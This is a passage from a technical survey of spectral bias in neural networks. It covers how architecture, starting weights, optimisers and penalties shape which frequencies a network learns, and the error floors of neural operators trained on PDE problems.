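Tracking a network's loss on new images, both with clean labels and with labels that contain the same wave, shows when it learned the wave. Once the network starts to fit the wave, the loss on wavy labels keeps falling while the loss on clean labels levels off or rises. The networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately and did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency more readily, so the strength of the bias depends on the architecture even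 when the training method stays the same.

The label test requires training a new network for every frequency, and it changes the labels, so it can't show how the training data affect the learned function. The other measurement works on a trained network. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one image into another in 50 to 100 equal steps and recorded the network's ten output probabilities at each step. Because this path is one-dimensional, they could use a Fourier transform along it to find the share of the variation above a fixed frequency. On functions of known frequency, this share rose with the frequency, as it should. For CIFAR10 they used 200 pairs of images within each class and 200 for every combination of two classes.

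During training, the share of fast variation rose along paths between classes and fell along paths within a class. More training data, better architectures and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also widened the gap between the two shares. RandAugment, which distorts the geometry and lighting of images, improved accuracy most and widened the gap most. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, widened the gap when the blending was light and narrowed it when it was heavy.

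In self-distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of an earlier network with the same architecture, its teacher, instead of from the original labels. The teacher had been trained with weight decay and stopped early. The student had a wider gap than its teacher and was more accurate. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that the teacher acts like the low-pass filter that engineers apply before sampling a signal, because it removes variation too fast for the training examples to determine.

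The label test supports the premise that networks learn slow variation first, but along the paths the trained network is smooth only within a class and changes quickly between classes. CIFAR10 labels are also constant within a class and jump at its border, so much of the final smoothness may come from the target and not from a general preference for slow functions. Results on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, support this reading. Variation between classes again became faster during training, but within classes it slowed in residual networks and sped up in some networks that combine convolution with attention. ResNet50 varied faster within classes whose images were more diverse.

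Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also made the label wave depend on how strongly an image contained a striped pattern of a chosen wavenumber. Their networks learned the wave more easily when the stripes were broad. They suggest several possible causes, including the abundance of broad patterns in natural images and the convolutional design, but don't decide between them. None of their experiments changes the optimiser, so they can't show how much of the bias comes from gradient descent.

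### Fourier features and sine activations

Coordinate networks store a picture, sound or shape as a function of position. Plain ReLU versions blur it, and engineers have mostly dealt with this by changing the architecture. One common change is the one that Combette and colleagues analysed, which replaces the position x with a list of sines and cosines, called Fourier features:

sin(l₁x), cos(l₁x), …, sin(l_D x), cos(l_D x)

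where the frequencies l₁ to l_D are random numbers, drawn once before training.

If the rest of the network is linear, the kernel entry for two positions x and x′ is the sum of cos(lⱼ(x − x′)) over all the frequencies lⱼ, because sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b). The cosines are all close to 1 for neighbouring positions, but have different signs and cancel for distant ones. With more widely spread frequencies, the cosines cancel at shorter distances, so a correction at one pixel affects fewer of the pixels around it.

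Suppose the frequencies, in cycles across the picture, are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue for a wave of k cycles is then proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), the zero-centred case of the formula from Combette and colleagues. The table compares the resulting learning speeds with those of a plain ReLU network under the 1/k² rule, with the speed for one cycle set to 1.

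| Cycles k | ReLU network on the position | Fourier features, σ = 10 | Fourier features, σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.004 |

The network still learns slow waves first, but it learns everything up to about σ cycles at nearly the same speed. Far above σ it learns almost nothing, so a poorly chosen σ can be worse than no Fourier features. In practice, the ReLU layers after the features combine the waves into new ones at sums and differences of the original frequencies, which widens the range and makes the cut-off less abrupt.

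The other common change is to use a sine activation, so that a hidden unit computes sin(2πa(wx + b)), where the designer chooses the constant a. The output's gradient with respect to a unit's output weight is then a wave of frequency a|w|. If only the output weights change, the eigenvalue for a given frequency depends on how many units have that frequency. With weights w between 0.1 and 1, for example, the units cover 1 to 10 cycles when a = 10 and 3 to 30 when a = 30, so the larger value adds fast waves but loses the slowest ones.

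Ramasinghe, Macdonald and Lucey tested the drawbacks of this in *On the Frequency-Bias of Coordinate-MLPs*. They trained coordinate networks on photographs, using a dense sample of pixels from the left half and 10 per cent of the pixels from the right half. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a rise of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold drop in mean squared error. Widening the spread of the Fourier features raised the PSNR of the left half from 29.9 to 32.2 dB, which cut the squared error by about 40 per cent. It lowered the PSNR of the right half from 22.3 to 19.1 dB, which doubled the error. Networks with sine activations had the same problem.

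Ramasinghe and colleagues used the same kind of gradient training in all these cases, but gradient descent did not make the wide-band networks smooth between samples. They became smooth when the loss included a penalty that discouraged the second-to-last layer from changing much when the position moved slightly. With this penalty, the Fourier-feature network scored 32.0 dB on the left and 22.9 dB on the right. Ramasinghe and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions may come more from the architecture than from the optimiser.

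### Starting with fast variation

The architecture also determines what the network computes before training, when its weights are random. A very wide ReLU network with random weights usually computes a slowly varying function. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) shows that in networks with S-shaped activations, however, changing the depth and the variance of the weights can make the preference for simple functions arbitrarily weak. *Neural Redshift* (2024) studied a wider range of architectures with random weights and found some form of spectral bias that does not depend on gradient descent.

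Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, tested whether this starting function affects the trained one. In the first experiment, networks with ReLU, Gaussian and sine activations fitted eight samples of a slow curve. With more layers, the ReLU network stayed smooth between the samples, while the other two became more erratic. Deeper Gaussian and sine networks also had more high-frequency energy before training, but deeper ReLU networks did not.

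That experiment changes the activation and the starting function together. In the next one, Ramasinghe and colleagues kept the ReLU architecture and changed only the starting weights. They trained the network on samples of a sine wave with a period of 2, taken at intervals of 1. From ordinary random weights, it recovered the slow wave. They then started a copy from weights already trained on a wave with a period of 0.2. This network fitted every sample by adding the slow wave, and the fast wave stayed in its output. The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring samples, so it has the same value at all of them, and gradient descent could fit the samples without removing it. A Gaussian network was rough between samples when trained from its usual random weights, but smooth when trained from much smaller ones.

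The error formula and the spline theorem of Jin and Montúfar both predict that the starting function leaves such a trace. The new evidence is that this also happens in deeper networks with other activations.

To give classifiers unusual starting weights, Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained nine architectures on randomly shuffled labels. They then trained the networks on the correct labels, without data augmentation, until the networks classified every training image correctly. On CIFAR10, the residual network ResNet-50 reached 87.2 per cent accuracy on new images from random starting weights and 62.7 per cent after training on shuffled labels. VGG16 fell from 88.2 to 71.6 per cent and DenseNet from 86.7 to 80.9 per cent. All nine architectures lost accuracy on all three image datasets. These results show that the starting weights matter, but they are weaker evidence that the frequencies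 present at the start are the reason, because memorising random labels probably does more to a network than add fast variation.

They also prove a form of spectral bias for any model trained by gradient descent in very small steps. At any moment in training, the rate at which a wave in the output changes tends to zero as its frequency goes to infinity. The theorem covers every common architecture because its assumptions are weak. It doesn't specify how quickly the rate falls with frequency, and it allows a network to learn a wave of 10 cycles before a wave of one. It is therefore consistent with the Fourier features whose frequencies scatter around a value other than zero, which reverse the usual order of learning.

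One of their results limits the argument about step size. They fitted 20 signals with ReLU and Gaussian networks, once from a smooth start and once from a rough one, and measured the sharpness at the end. With ReLU, the smooth fits were flatter, with an average sharpness of about 50,000 against 258,000 for the rough fits. With the Gaussian activation, the smooth fits were sharper, at about 26,500 against 12,600. A large step size favours flat minima, so with the Gaussian activation it could favour the rougher function.

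Pretraining can change the learning speeds as well as the starting function. In *Target Noise*, Wang and Alkhalifah (2026) computed the neural tangent kernel of a sine network with three layers of 256 units. With the standard starting weights, the eigenvalues fell quickly and the eigenvectors moved from slow patterns to fast ones, so even this network learns slow variation first. They then trained the network for 200 steps to reproduce an image of random noise and computed the kernel again. The eigenvalues now fell much more slowly, and the eigenvectors looked like noise and were not ordered by frequency. From this start, the network recovered the fine detail of a photograph within 50 steps, while a network with the same architecture and optimiser but the standard starting weights still produced a blurred picture.

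### Changing the optimiser

If the order of learning comes from the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues, an optimiser that compensates for the spread should remove that order. Preconditioned methods do this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. The Gauss–Newton method, for example, uses the network's linear approximation to calculate the weight change that would correct all the errors at once, then moves a fraction η of the way. Each step multiplies every component of the error by 1 − η, whatever its eigenvalue.

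The calculation becomes unreliable for very small eigenvalues, so the Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a constant μ. A component with eigenvalue λ then learns at a speed proportional to λ/(λ + μ). If a wave with k cycles has eigenvalue 1/k², gradient descent learns a 100-cycle wave 10,000 times more slowly than a one-cycle wave. With μ = 0.0001, the Levenberg–Marquardt method learns the 100-cycle wave about half as fast as the one-cycle wave.

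Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, checked this by measuring the error at each frequency. They fitted a small network to a sum of three waves, sampled at 100 points, and tracked the ten lowest frequencies. With stochastic gradient descent, the low frequencies converged first. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at all ten fell at nearly the same rate, and Levenberg–Marquardt was in between. The advantage ended when the network left the kernel regime. The fastest wave had only 3.5 cycles, but *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) reports a similar result with waves of up to 8 cycles. In a tanh network with 1,000 units, a version of Newton's method learned the frequencies more evenly than gradient descent did.

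Equal speeds do not necessarily change where training ends. In the kernel regime, each Gauss–Newton step is a combination of the gradients at the training examples, as in ordinary gradient descent. If both methods run until they fit the data exactly, they reach the same solution, the one closest to the starting weights. In the two-weight example, both go from (0, 0) to (1, 2). This kind of preconditioning therefore removes the blur caused by stopping early but does not change the final function between the samples.

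Adam does change the solution. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. In the two-weight example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, and the division cancels the difference. Both weights move by the same amount and end near (1.67, 1.67). If w₁ multiplies a fast wave and w₂ a slow wave of twice the height, the fast wave contributes 1.67 of the required 5, compared with 1 under plain gradient descent. So the choice of optimiser can also weaken the preference for slow variation in an exact fit.

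Jiang and colleagues found that, outside the kernel regime, learning all frequencies faster could make a network less accurate on new data. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. Its accuracy on new sums reached 100 per cent with Adam but stalled at 45 per cent with Gauss–Newton. On handwritten digits, Levenberg–Marquardt also did worse than the usual methods, but 2,000 steps of it followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay, recovered the full accuracy. Jiang and colleagues think preconditioned methods stay too close to the kernel regime, where the network can't develop new internal features. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the less accurate functions were rougher.

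Research on Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts the step for a whole weight matrix at once, can cause confusion here. Such work often uses "spectral" for the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how far the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) is an example, and its results do not concern the frequencies of the learned function. The evidence from coordinate networks is more relevant, though indirect. McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations*, trained networks to store 24 photographs and changed the activation and the optimiser separately:

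| Network | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 22.8 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Sine activations | 39.3 dB | 41.4 dB |

The reported error covers the whole picture, not each frequency, but the ReLU network trained with Adam visibly lacks fine detail in the example images. Changing the optimiser cut the ReLU network's squared error to about a fifth, so its blur did not come from the architecture alone. Changing the activation had a larger effect with either optimiser.

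### Whether "implicit regularisation by gradient descent" is the right name

The name "implicit regularisation" is accurate in that no penalty appears in the loss, but it can wrongly suggest that gradient descent itself prefers smooth functions. Gradient descent produces a smooth curve from one set of starting weights and a rough one from another, and it learns slow waves first with one set of input features and fast waves first with another. Ainslie and colleagues similarly conclude that, in networks that map one field to another, the order of learning can change with the architecture, the data or the algorithm.

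Gradient descent itself contributes in two ways. It learns components with larger eigenvalues faster, although a preconditioned method can remove this difference in speed, and it leaves unchanged whatever the training examples do not determine. The learned function is smooth when both the starting function and the corrections made during training are smooth, which depends on the network's design. These conditions usually hold for a ReLU network with ordinary starting weights trained on natural images, which is probably why early work could treat the effect as a property of training.

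Gradient training favours slowly varying functions only for particular networks and starting weights. The starting weights also affect whether this preference lasts to the end of training.

### A penalty as a low-pass filter

Explicit penalties provide a comparison because an experimenter can switch them off. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, studied one such penalty, weight decay (L2 regularisation). Lu first fitted a small ReLU network to sin 5x + sin 20x + sin 50x and measured the share of each wave's variance that the network reproduced.

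| Wave | No penalty | Moderate weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin 5x | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin 20x | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| sin 50x | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The column without a penalty already shows strong low-pass filtering. Moderate weight decay strengthened it, though it reduced the middle wave by a larger proportion than the fastest one. When weight decay was strong, the network lost much of the slow wave as well.

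Lu then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR10 for 50 passes through the data. This experiment measured the frequencies of the weights, a third kind of frequency besides input frequency and wavenumber. A convolutional layer slides 3 by 3 grids of weights over the image, and a grid whose neighbouring weights have opposite signs responds to fine patterns. Without a penalty, the high-frequency energy of the weights grew to about 5.5 times its starting value by the end of training. It grew to 2.4 times with weight decay and 2.6 times with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

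Lu interprets this as evidence that weight decay is a low-pass filter. But weight decay shrinks all weights, and Lu compares the high-frequency energy only with its own starting value, so the result would be the same if the low-frequency energy had shrunk in the same proportion. The measurement therefore doesn't distinguish low-pass filtering from a general reduction in weight size. Shrinking a whole grid of weights also has little effect on the function ResNet-18 computes, because the network rescales the output of its convolutional layers.

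Lu tested the classifier's robustness by altering the images. On ordinary test images, the network with weight decay was 94.5 per cent accurate, against 92.0 per cent for the network without it. Its lead grew to more than 6 points when Lu blurred the images or lowered their resolution, as one would expect if it relied less on fine patterns. But when Lu added random noise to every pixel, its accuracy fell faster than the other network's. A true low-pass filter should have helped, because most of the energy of such noise is in fine patterns. Lu suggests that the network with weight decay had become too specialised in clean, smooth images and lacked spare features to fall back on, but did not test this explanation.

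### Detail and noise

A network that learns fast variation sooner also learns fast noise sooner. Suppose we add a slow wave of one cycle, with height 1 and noise of 0.3, to the earlier wave of ten cycles, which has a height of 0.1 and the same noise. With eigenvalues of 1/k², the error is lowest if training stops when the network has learned about 90 per cent of the slow wave and about 2 per cent of the fast one. The total squared error in the heights is then 0.092. If both waves have the same eigenvalue, the network learns the same fraction of each at every moment. The lowest possible error is then 0.153, two-thirds higher, when training stops at 85 per cent of both. Real images contain many more fast patterns than slow ones, so equal learning speeds should increase the error more there.

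Wang and Alkhalifah restored a noisy photograph by training a convolutional network to reproduce it and stopping early. A network pretrained on noise recovered detail sooner than one with ordinary starting weights, but after about 1,500 steps it began to fit the noise and its output moved away from the clean photograph. The other network was still improving slowly at that point.

Vyas, Kayabasi and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations*, measured both sides of the trade-off between storing detail and removing noise. They trained six-layer sine networks on ten images at once, either photographs of faces or one of several kinds of artificial noise. They kept the first five layers as a starting point and attached a new, random last layer. They then fitted the network to a new photograph of a face for 2,000 steps to see how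 much detail it could store. In a separate test, they fitted it to a noisy photograph and recorded how close it came to the clean one at its best step.

| Starting weights | Fit to a clean photograph | Best result on a noisy photograph | Step of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random weights | 44.9 dB | 28.3 dB | 139 |
| Pretrained on face photographs | 57.8 dB | 27.3 dB | 70 |
| Pretrained on noise with the spectrum of natural images | 56.4 dB | 27.6 dB | 78 |
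| Pretrained on uniform noise | 85.7 dB | 23.0 dB | 73 |

Uniform noise has equal energy at every wavenumber. Pretraining on it cut the squared error on clean photographs by a factor of about 12,000, although a fit of 44.9 dB already looks nearly perfect. On noisy photographs, the pretrained network had more than three times the squared error of the standard network, even when each was stopped at its best step. Stopping earlier can't fix this, because the pretrained network no longer learns the picture before the noise.

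The trade-off is milder when the learning order suits the image. In natural images, energy falls with wavenumber. After pretraining on noise that follows the same pattern but contains no faces or objects, the network's fit to clean photographs improved by 11.5 dB, and it lost only 0.7 dB on noisy ones. It also reached its best result in about half as many steps as the standard network.

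## Networks that map fields to fields: the error floor

If a network stores a picture and its output varies smoothly with its input, the picture is blurred. For a network that maps one field to another, the claim that such smoothness blurs the output needs separate evidence.

A neural operator is a network that learns a rule for turning one field into another. The rule might turn the load on a beam into the shape of the bent beam, or today's weather into tomorrow's. In the best-known design, the Fourier neural operator, each layer has two branches. One splits the field into waves, discards those above a chosen wavenumber, multiplies each remaining wave by learned weights and adds the waves back together. The other applies the same learned weights at every grid point separately. The layer then adds the two results and passes the sum through an activation.

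### Smoothness in the input and detail in the output

When a network's input is a position, the eigenvalues of its kernel fall with frequency, so it learns high wavenumbers more slowly. The kernel of a neural operator compares whole input fields, and its eigenvalues need not fall with the wavenumber of the output. Work on neural operators often applies the theory for position inputs directly. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), for example, reasons that networks learn high wavenumbers orders of magnitude more slowly because the kernel's eigenvalues fall with frequency.

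In the Poisson equation for a stretched string, a sine-wave load of height f with k half-cycles produces the same wave with height f/(π²k²). Plotted against the load, each response height is a straight line through the origin, so it has no curvature, and the lines for the fine waves are the least steep. A network biased towards functions with little curvature, as in the spline and step-size theorems, would therefore have no reason to get the fine waves wrong.

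Input smoothness can still matter in other problems. A DeepONet, another common neural operator, keeps the two kinds of frequency apart. Its output at position x for an input field f is

u(x) = b₁(f) t₁(x) + … + b_N(f) t_N(x)

One part of the network, the trunk, computes the patterns t from the position, and the other, the branch, computes their heights b from the input field. If the trunk varies too slowly with position, the output is blurred, as in a network that stores a picture. If the branch varies too slowly with the input field, the patterns may be sharp but have the wrong heights.

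Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, measured the trunk's and branch's errors separately. With about 50 patterns or more, nearly all the error came from the branch. They then isolated the branch's error by replacing the trunk with the patterns that best capture the training data. For the Korteweg–de Vries and Burgers equations, which describe nonlinear waves, the network had larger errors for the heights that change quickly as the input field changes. For an advection–diffusion equation there was no such trend. Their estimates of the heights' frequencies are rough for these equations, but slowly varying heights also had smaller errors in artificial data whose frequencies they chose.

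A preference for slow variation with the input can therefore remove fine detail if the heights of the fine patterns are the ones that change quickly with the input, but they aren't in the string problem.

### Five models of a loaded string

Ainslie and colleagues trained five models to compute the shape of the string from its load at 128 grid points:

- a diagonal model with one adjustable multiplier for each of the 32 longest sine waves, and nothing for the rest
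- a linear Fourier neural operator, without activations
- an ordinary Fourier neural operator, with an activation called the GELU, a smoothed ReLU
- a dense network, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, also with the GELU
- a dense network of the same depth and width without activations, which can only compute a linear rule.

The loads were drawn at random, using either white forcing, in which every wave in the load has the same variance, or smooth forcing, in which the variance falls as 1/k⁴. Every model was trained with Adam on squared error for 12,000 steps, with 512 new loads at each step. The load determines the shape of the string exactly and the supply of examples is unlimited, so neither unpredictable detail nor a shortage of data can explain the errors that remained.

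### Learning order follows the variance of the inputs

When the model is a single matrix M that multiplies the load f, the learning order can be calculated exactly. Let Δ = M − A⁻¹, where A⁻¹ is the matrix that gives the true solution. The error for a load f is then Δf, and the slope of the average loss with respect to M is ΔΣ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the loads. For very small steps of gradient descent, this gives

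Δ(t) = Δ(0) exp(−Σt)

The sine waves are the eigenvectors of Σ here, and the eigenvalue of the wave vₖ is its variance σₖ² in the loads. So

Δ(t)vₖ = exp(−σₖ²t) Δ(0)vₖ

How fast the model learns its response to a wave depends only on how strongly that wave varies in the training loads. The physics, represented by A, affects the starting error but not the speed. Under smooth forcing, the model learns its response to a wave with k = 10 at a ten-thousandth of the speed for k = 1, whereas under white forcing it learns the response to every wave at the same speed.

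As expected, the linear dense network's error fell to the computer's rounding error by about step 4,000 under white forcing, but stalled at a typical 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per grid point under smooth forcing. The architecture, optimiser and equation were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the data.

These runs also test a common explanation of the learning order. Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral bias in physics-informed and operator learning*, point out that low wavenumbers usually hold most of the energy in a solution and so make up most of the squared error, so training reduces the error there first. But under white forcing the wave amplitudes in the solution still fall as 1/k², and the linear dense network learned all the waves, so low energy in the output did not by itself prevent a wave from being learned.

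### An error that is the same at every wavenumber

With activations, however, the errors of the dense network and the Fourier neural operator both levelled off far above rounding error, even under white forcing, where the loads contain every wave equally. In the dense network, the remaining error was almost the same at all wavenumbers beyond the lowest few. Further training lowered this error floor but did not change its shape.

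A flat error floor looks like a failure to learn fine detail because the true signal weakens as wavenumber increases. Suppose the wave at wavenumber k has height 1/k⁴, as it does under smooth forcing up to a constant factor, and the error is 0.0001 at every wavenumber. The error is then 0.01% of the wave's height at k = 1 and 100% at k = 10.

| Wavenumber k | True height | Relative error, floor 0.0001 | Relative error, floor 0.00001 |
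|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.000006 | 1,600% | 160% |

With the higher floor, the error exceeds the signal beyond k = 10. Cutting the floor to a tenth raises this crossing point only to about k = 18, and raising it to k = 100 would require a floor 10,000 times lower. If the heights fell as 1/k² instead, as they do under white forcing, the original floor of 0.0001 would not overtake the signal until k = 100. How severe spectral bias looks therefore depends on how steeply the true spectrum falls, even when the error floor is the same.

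In the experiment with smooth forcing, the dense network with activations had a typical error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the true solution falls to that level at about k = 7. So the network reproduces only about 7 of the 128 waves with an error smaller than the signal. But the total error is only about half a per cent of the solution's typical size, and a plot of the output lies almost on top of the true curve.

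Beyond the crossing, the true spectrum keeps falling while the network's output stays at the level of the floor, so the output has too much energy at high wavenumbers, where a blurred output would have too little. In the example, a wave with k = 20 would come out about 16 times too tall. This excess is fine-scale noise, which is a different danger for a model that runs on its own output.

The diagonal model, by contrast, has a true spectral deficit, because its output is exactly zero beyond the 32nd wave.

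### Why the floor is flat

Ainslie and colleagues listed the errors at all grid points of all training examples in a single column to find where the remaining error lies. The earlier error equation still holds for this column, with a larger matrix K that describes how a correction at one grid point of one example changes the output at any grid point of any example. K includes the rescaling that Adam applies to each weight. Because K changes during training, they computed it over the last 100 steps. It therefore describes where the error remains, but not how it got there.

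Most of the error lies along eigenvectors of K with tiny eigenvalues. In the dense network with activations under white forcing, 60 per cent of the squared error shrinks by less than one part in 100,000 per step, so 12,000 steps would remove at most about 11 per cent of that portion.

The eigenvalues determine how much error remains, and the eigenvectors determine which wavenumbers it appears at. In the linear Fourier neural operator under smooth forcing, each eigenvector is a single sine wave, so the network learns each wave at its own speed and the finest waves last, as in the textbook picture of spectral bias. In the dense networks, each eigenvector mixes the sine waves as thoroughly as a randomly chosen direction would. Each slow eigenvector therefore leaves some error at every wavenumber, and many of them together leave a flat floor. All wavenumbers beyond the crossing reached their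 final error at essentially the same training step.

The formula for the single matrix shows how this can happen even without activations. The starting error in the model's response to wave k is an output field, Δ(0)vₖ. In a diagonal model this field contains only wave k, but in a dense matrix with random starting weights it contains every wave in similar amounts. If the loads rarely contain the wave k = 100, the model's wrong response to it persists and adds error at all output wavenumbers, including the low ones.

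The ordinary Fourier neural operator lies between these cases. Its eigenvectors each combine up to about ten waves, and its floor is almost flat.

### Three sources of slow learning

Ainslie and colleagues trace the tiny eigenvalues to the data, to coupling between training examples and to waves that the model can't represent.

Where the data are the cause, some patterns rarely appear in the inputs, so training rarely corrects the network's response to them. The remedy is to train on inputs with more equal variance, or to compensate for the imbalance in the loss or the optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which could offset the imbalance, but it also adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. By the end of training, the typical gradient had fallen below this constant for at least 93.5 per cent of the weights in the two models with activations. For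 those weights, Adam works like ordinary gradient descent, and the imbalance in the data slows learning again.

Training examples are coupled because they share the same weights. In the earlier case of two training examples, this coupling gave the difference between their errors an eigenvalue of only 0.2. Without it, both eigenvalues would be 1. Ainslie and colleagues removed the coupling from the dense network with activations by deleting from K all the terms that link different examples. This eliminated the slow directions that held the network's error. In the ordinary Fourier neural operator, the same deletion removed only part of the slow error.

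More variety in the training inputs doesn't fix this, because white forcing already contains every wave equally. The obstacle is the network's shared weights, so a remedy has to change the network or the optimiser. One candidate is to widen the network. Heinlein and Taraz found that gradient descent steps that reduced a DeepONet's error in one output pattern tended to increase its error in others, and that this interference was much weaker in wider networks. This evidence is only indirect, because the interference is between output patterns rather than examples.

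A wave that the model can't represent has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Changing the data, loss or optimiser won't recover it, so the architecture has to change. Khodakarami and colleagues conclude that spectral bias comes mainly from optimisation, because methods like Gauss–Newton learn all frequencies at the same speed. Their derivation assumes that the network can represent the whole error, so their argument doesn't cover such waves.

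### Keeping more Fourier modes

Most Fourier neural operators discard waves above a cut-off frequency in every layer. Kong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Frequency Bias of Fourier Neural Operators in 3D Seismic Wavefield Simulations*, call this step "essentially a low-pass filter", but the activation still combines the remaining waves into new, finer ones. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Fourier Neural Operators from a Spectral Perspective*, found that a Fourier neural operator's error above the cut-off resembles that of a DeepONet.

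If truncation is the main cause of the error, raising the cut-off should reduce it. Qin and colleagues tried this on Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous material. The error did not fall, and it rose at the upper end of the retained range. The network now had weights for the fine waves, but training did not fit them well.

They attribute this to the concentration of energy in a few waves. In one of their fluid data sets, 1.2 per cent of the Fourier coefficients held 99 per cent of the energy. The waves with the most energy were not always the longest. In a reaction–diffusion problem, most of the energy lay between wavenumbers 5 and 10, and in that range the Fourier neural operator improved most on a convolutional network.

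This fits the linear formula, in which learning speed follows variance in the data. But in four of the five problems the input is the previous state of the same system, so the input and output have similar spectra and these problems can't show which one matters. The two spectra differ in the white-forcing runs on the string, and those results suggest that the input matters.

### Training a second network on the error of the first

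Qin and colleagues reduced the error by training in stages. They trained one Fourier neural operator as usual, then trained a second to predict the first one's error, and added the two outputs. The second network receives the original input and the first network's prediction. To check that the benefit didn't come from the extra weights, they also trained single networks with at least as many weights as the pair. The table gives the error as a percentage of the solution's size.

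| Problem | Single network | Best larger single network | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Fluid flow, higher viscosity | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Fluid flow, lower viscosity | 6.03 | 5.94 | 3.51 |
| Shallow water | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 1.90 | 1.69 | 0.66 |

Using two stages cut the error by 42 to 72 per cent, while using a larger network cut it by at most 16 per cent. On the lower-viscosity fluid problem, the two-stage model took about as long to train as the larger single networks. With further stages, a Fourier neural operator also benefited from a higher cut-off.

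Qin and colleagues attribute the gain to the data, because the first network removes most of the error from the strong waves and the weak waves then make up a larger share of what is left. The linear formula suggests that this can't be the whole reason, since a second linear model trained on the same loads would have the same relative speeds as the first, whatever its target. But the second network starts with new weights and has its own kernel, so error stuck in the first network's slow directions need not lie in the second's. If that is the reason, training in stages addresses the coupling between examples as well as the imbalance in the data. It can't help with a wave that neither network can represent.

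Kong and colleagues applied the same method to earthquake waves in a 5 km cube of rock, training on 15,000 simulations. The second stage cut the average error by about a third and raised the correlation with the true ground motion from 0.89 to 0.96. Before the second stage, the error grew steadily with wave frequency across the 2 to 6 Hz range, but afterwards it grew only slightly.

Truncation probably didn't cause the original bias. A 6 Hz shear wave at the average speed of 3 km/s is 0.5 km long, so ten wavelengths fit across the block, while the network kept 30 modes in each direction. Kong and colleagues also saw the bias when they trained a separate network for each frequency, so strong low-frequency waves in a shared loss can't be the only reason for it.

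### Changing the loss or the network's features

Another remedy is to weight errors in fine waves more heavily in the loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating spectral bias for the multiscale operator learning*, add the error in the solution's slope to the usual error, which gives an H¹ loss. The slope of a sine wave is proportional to its wavenumber k, so for an error of a given amplitude, the squared slope error grows as k².

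In the linear model, if the loss weights errors at output wavenumber j by j², the error that a load wave k causes there shrinks at a rate of j²σₖ² instead of σₖ². For a diagonal model under smooth forcing, the learning speed then falls as 1/k² instead of 1/k⁴, so the model learns the k = 10 wave 100 times more slowly than the longest wave, instead of 10,000 times. In a dense model, the floor would no longer be flat, because error at high output wavenumbers would shrink faster.

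Liu and colleagues combine this loss with a new architecture, the hierarchical attention neural operator. It groups neighbouring patches of the field into larger and larger blocks and lets each block exchange information only with nearby blocks of the same size. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, whereas ordinary attention compares every patch with every other. In tests on materials whose properties vary rapidly from place to place, a Fourier neural operator recovered only the averaged behaviour of the solution's slope, while theirs followed the fine oscillations. The loss addresses the imbalance in the data and the architecture changes what the network can represent easily, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

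Reweighting can also do harm when examples are limited. The loss of a standard DeepONet weights each output pattern in proportion to its variance in the data. Heinlein and Taraz found that, with this loss, plain gradient descent learned only about ten patterns and Adam about 30. When they weighted all patterns equally under gradient descent, the training error fell for every pattern, but on new inputs the network predicted the weakest patterns hardly better than if it had set their heights to zero. An intermediate weighting gave the lowest test error for gradient descent, while the standard loss was best for Adam. The string models could not overfit in this way because they saw new loads at every step. A weather model learns from a fixed record, so equal learning speeds might mainly help it memorise fine detail.

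A less direct way to change the learning speeds is to amplify the high-frequency components of the network's internal features. *Mitigating Spectral Bias in Neural Operators via High-Frequency Scaling for Physical Systems* (Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues, 2026) does this in convolutional operators and reports more accurate predictions of single-phase and two-phase flows. Amplification doesn't change the training data, so it probably works by raising the small eigenvalues, but it can't restore detail that the network has already discarded.

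### Detail from measurements

All these methods are meant to extract more detail from the same inputs. *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (2026) instead combines a neural operator with measurements from sensors that cover 5 or 2 per cent of a three-dimensional field of elastic waves. A diffusion model generates a field that agrees with both. The neural operator alone lost energy at high frequencies, and so did the diffusion model when it used only the sensor measurements.

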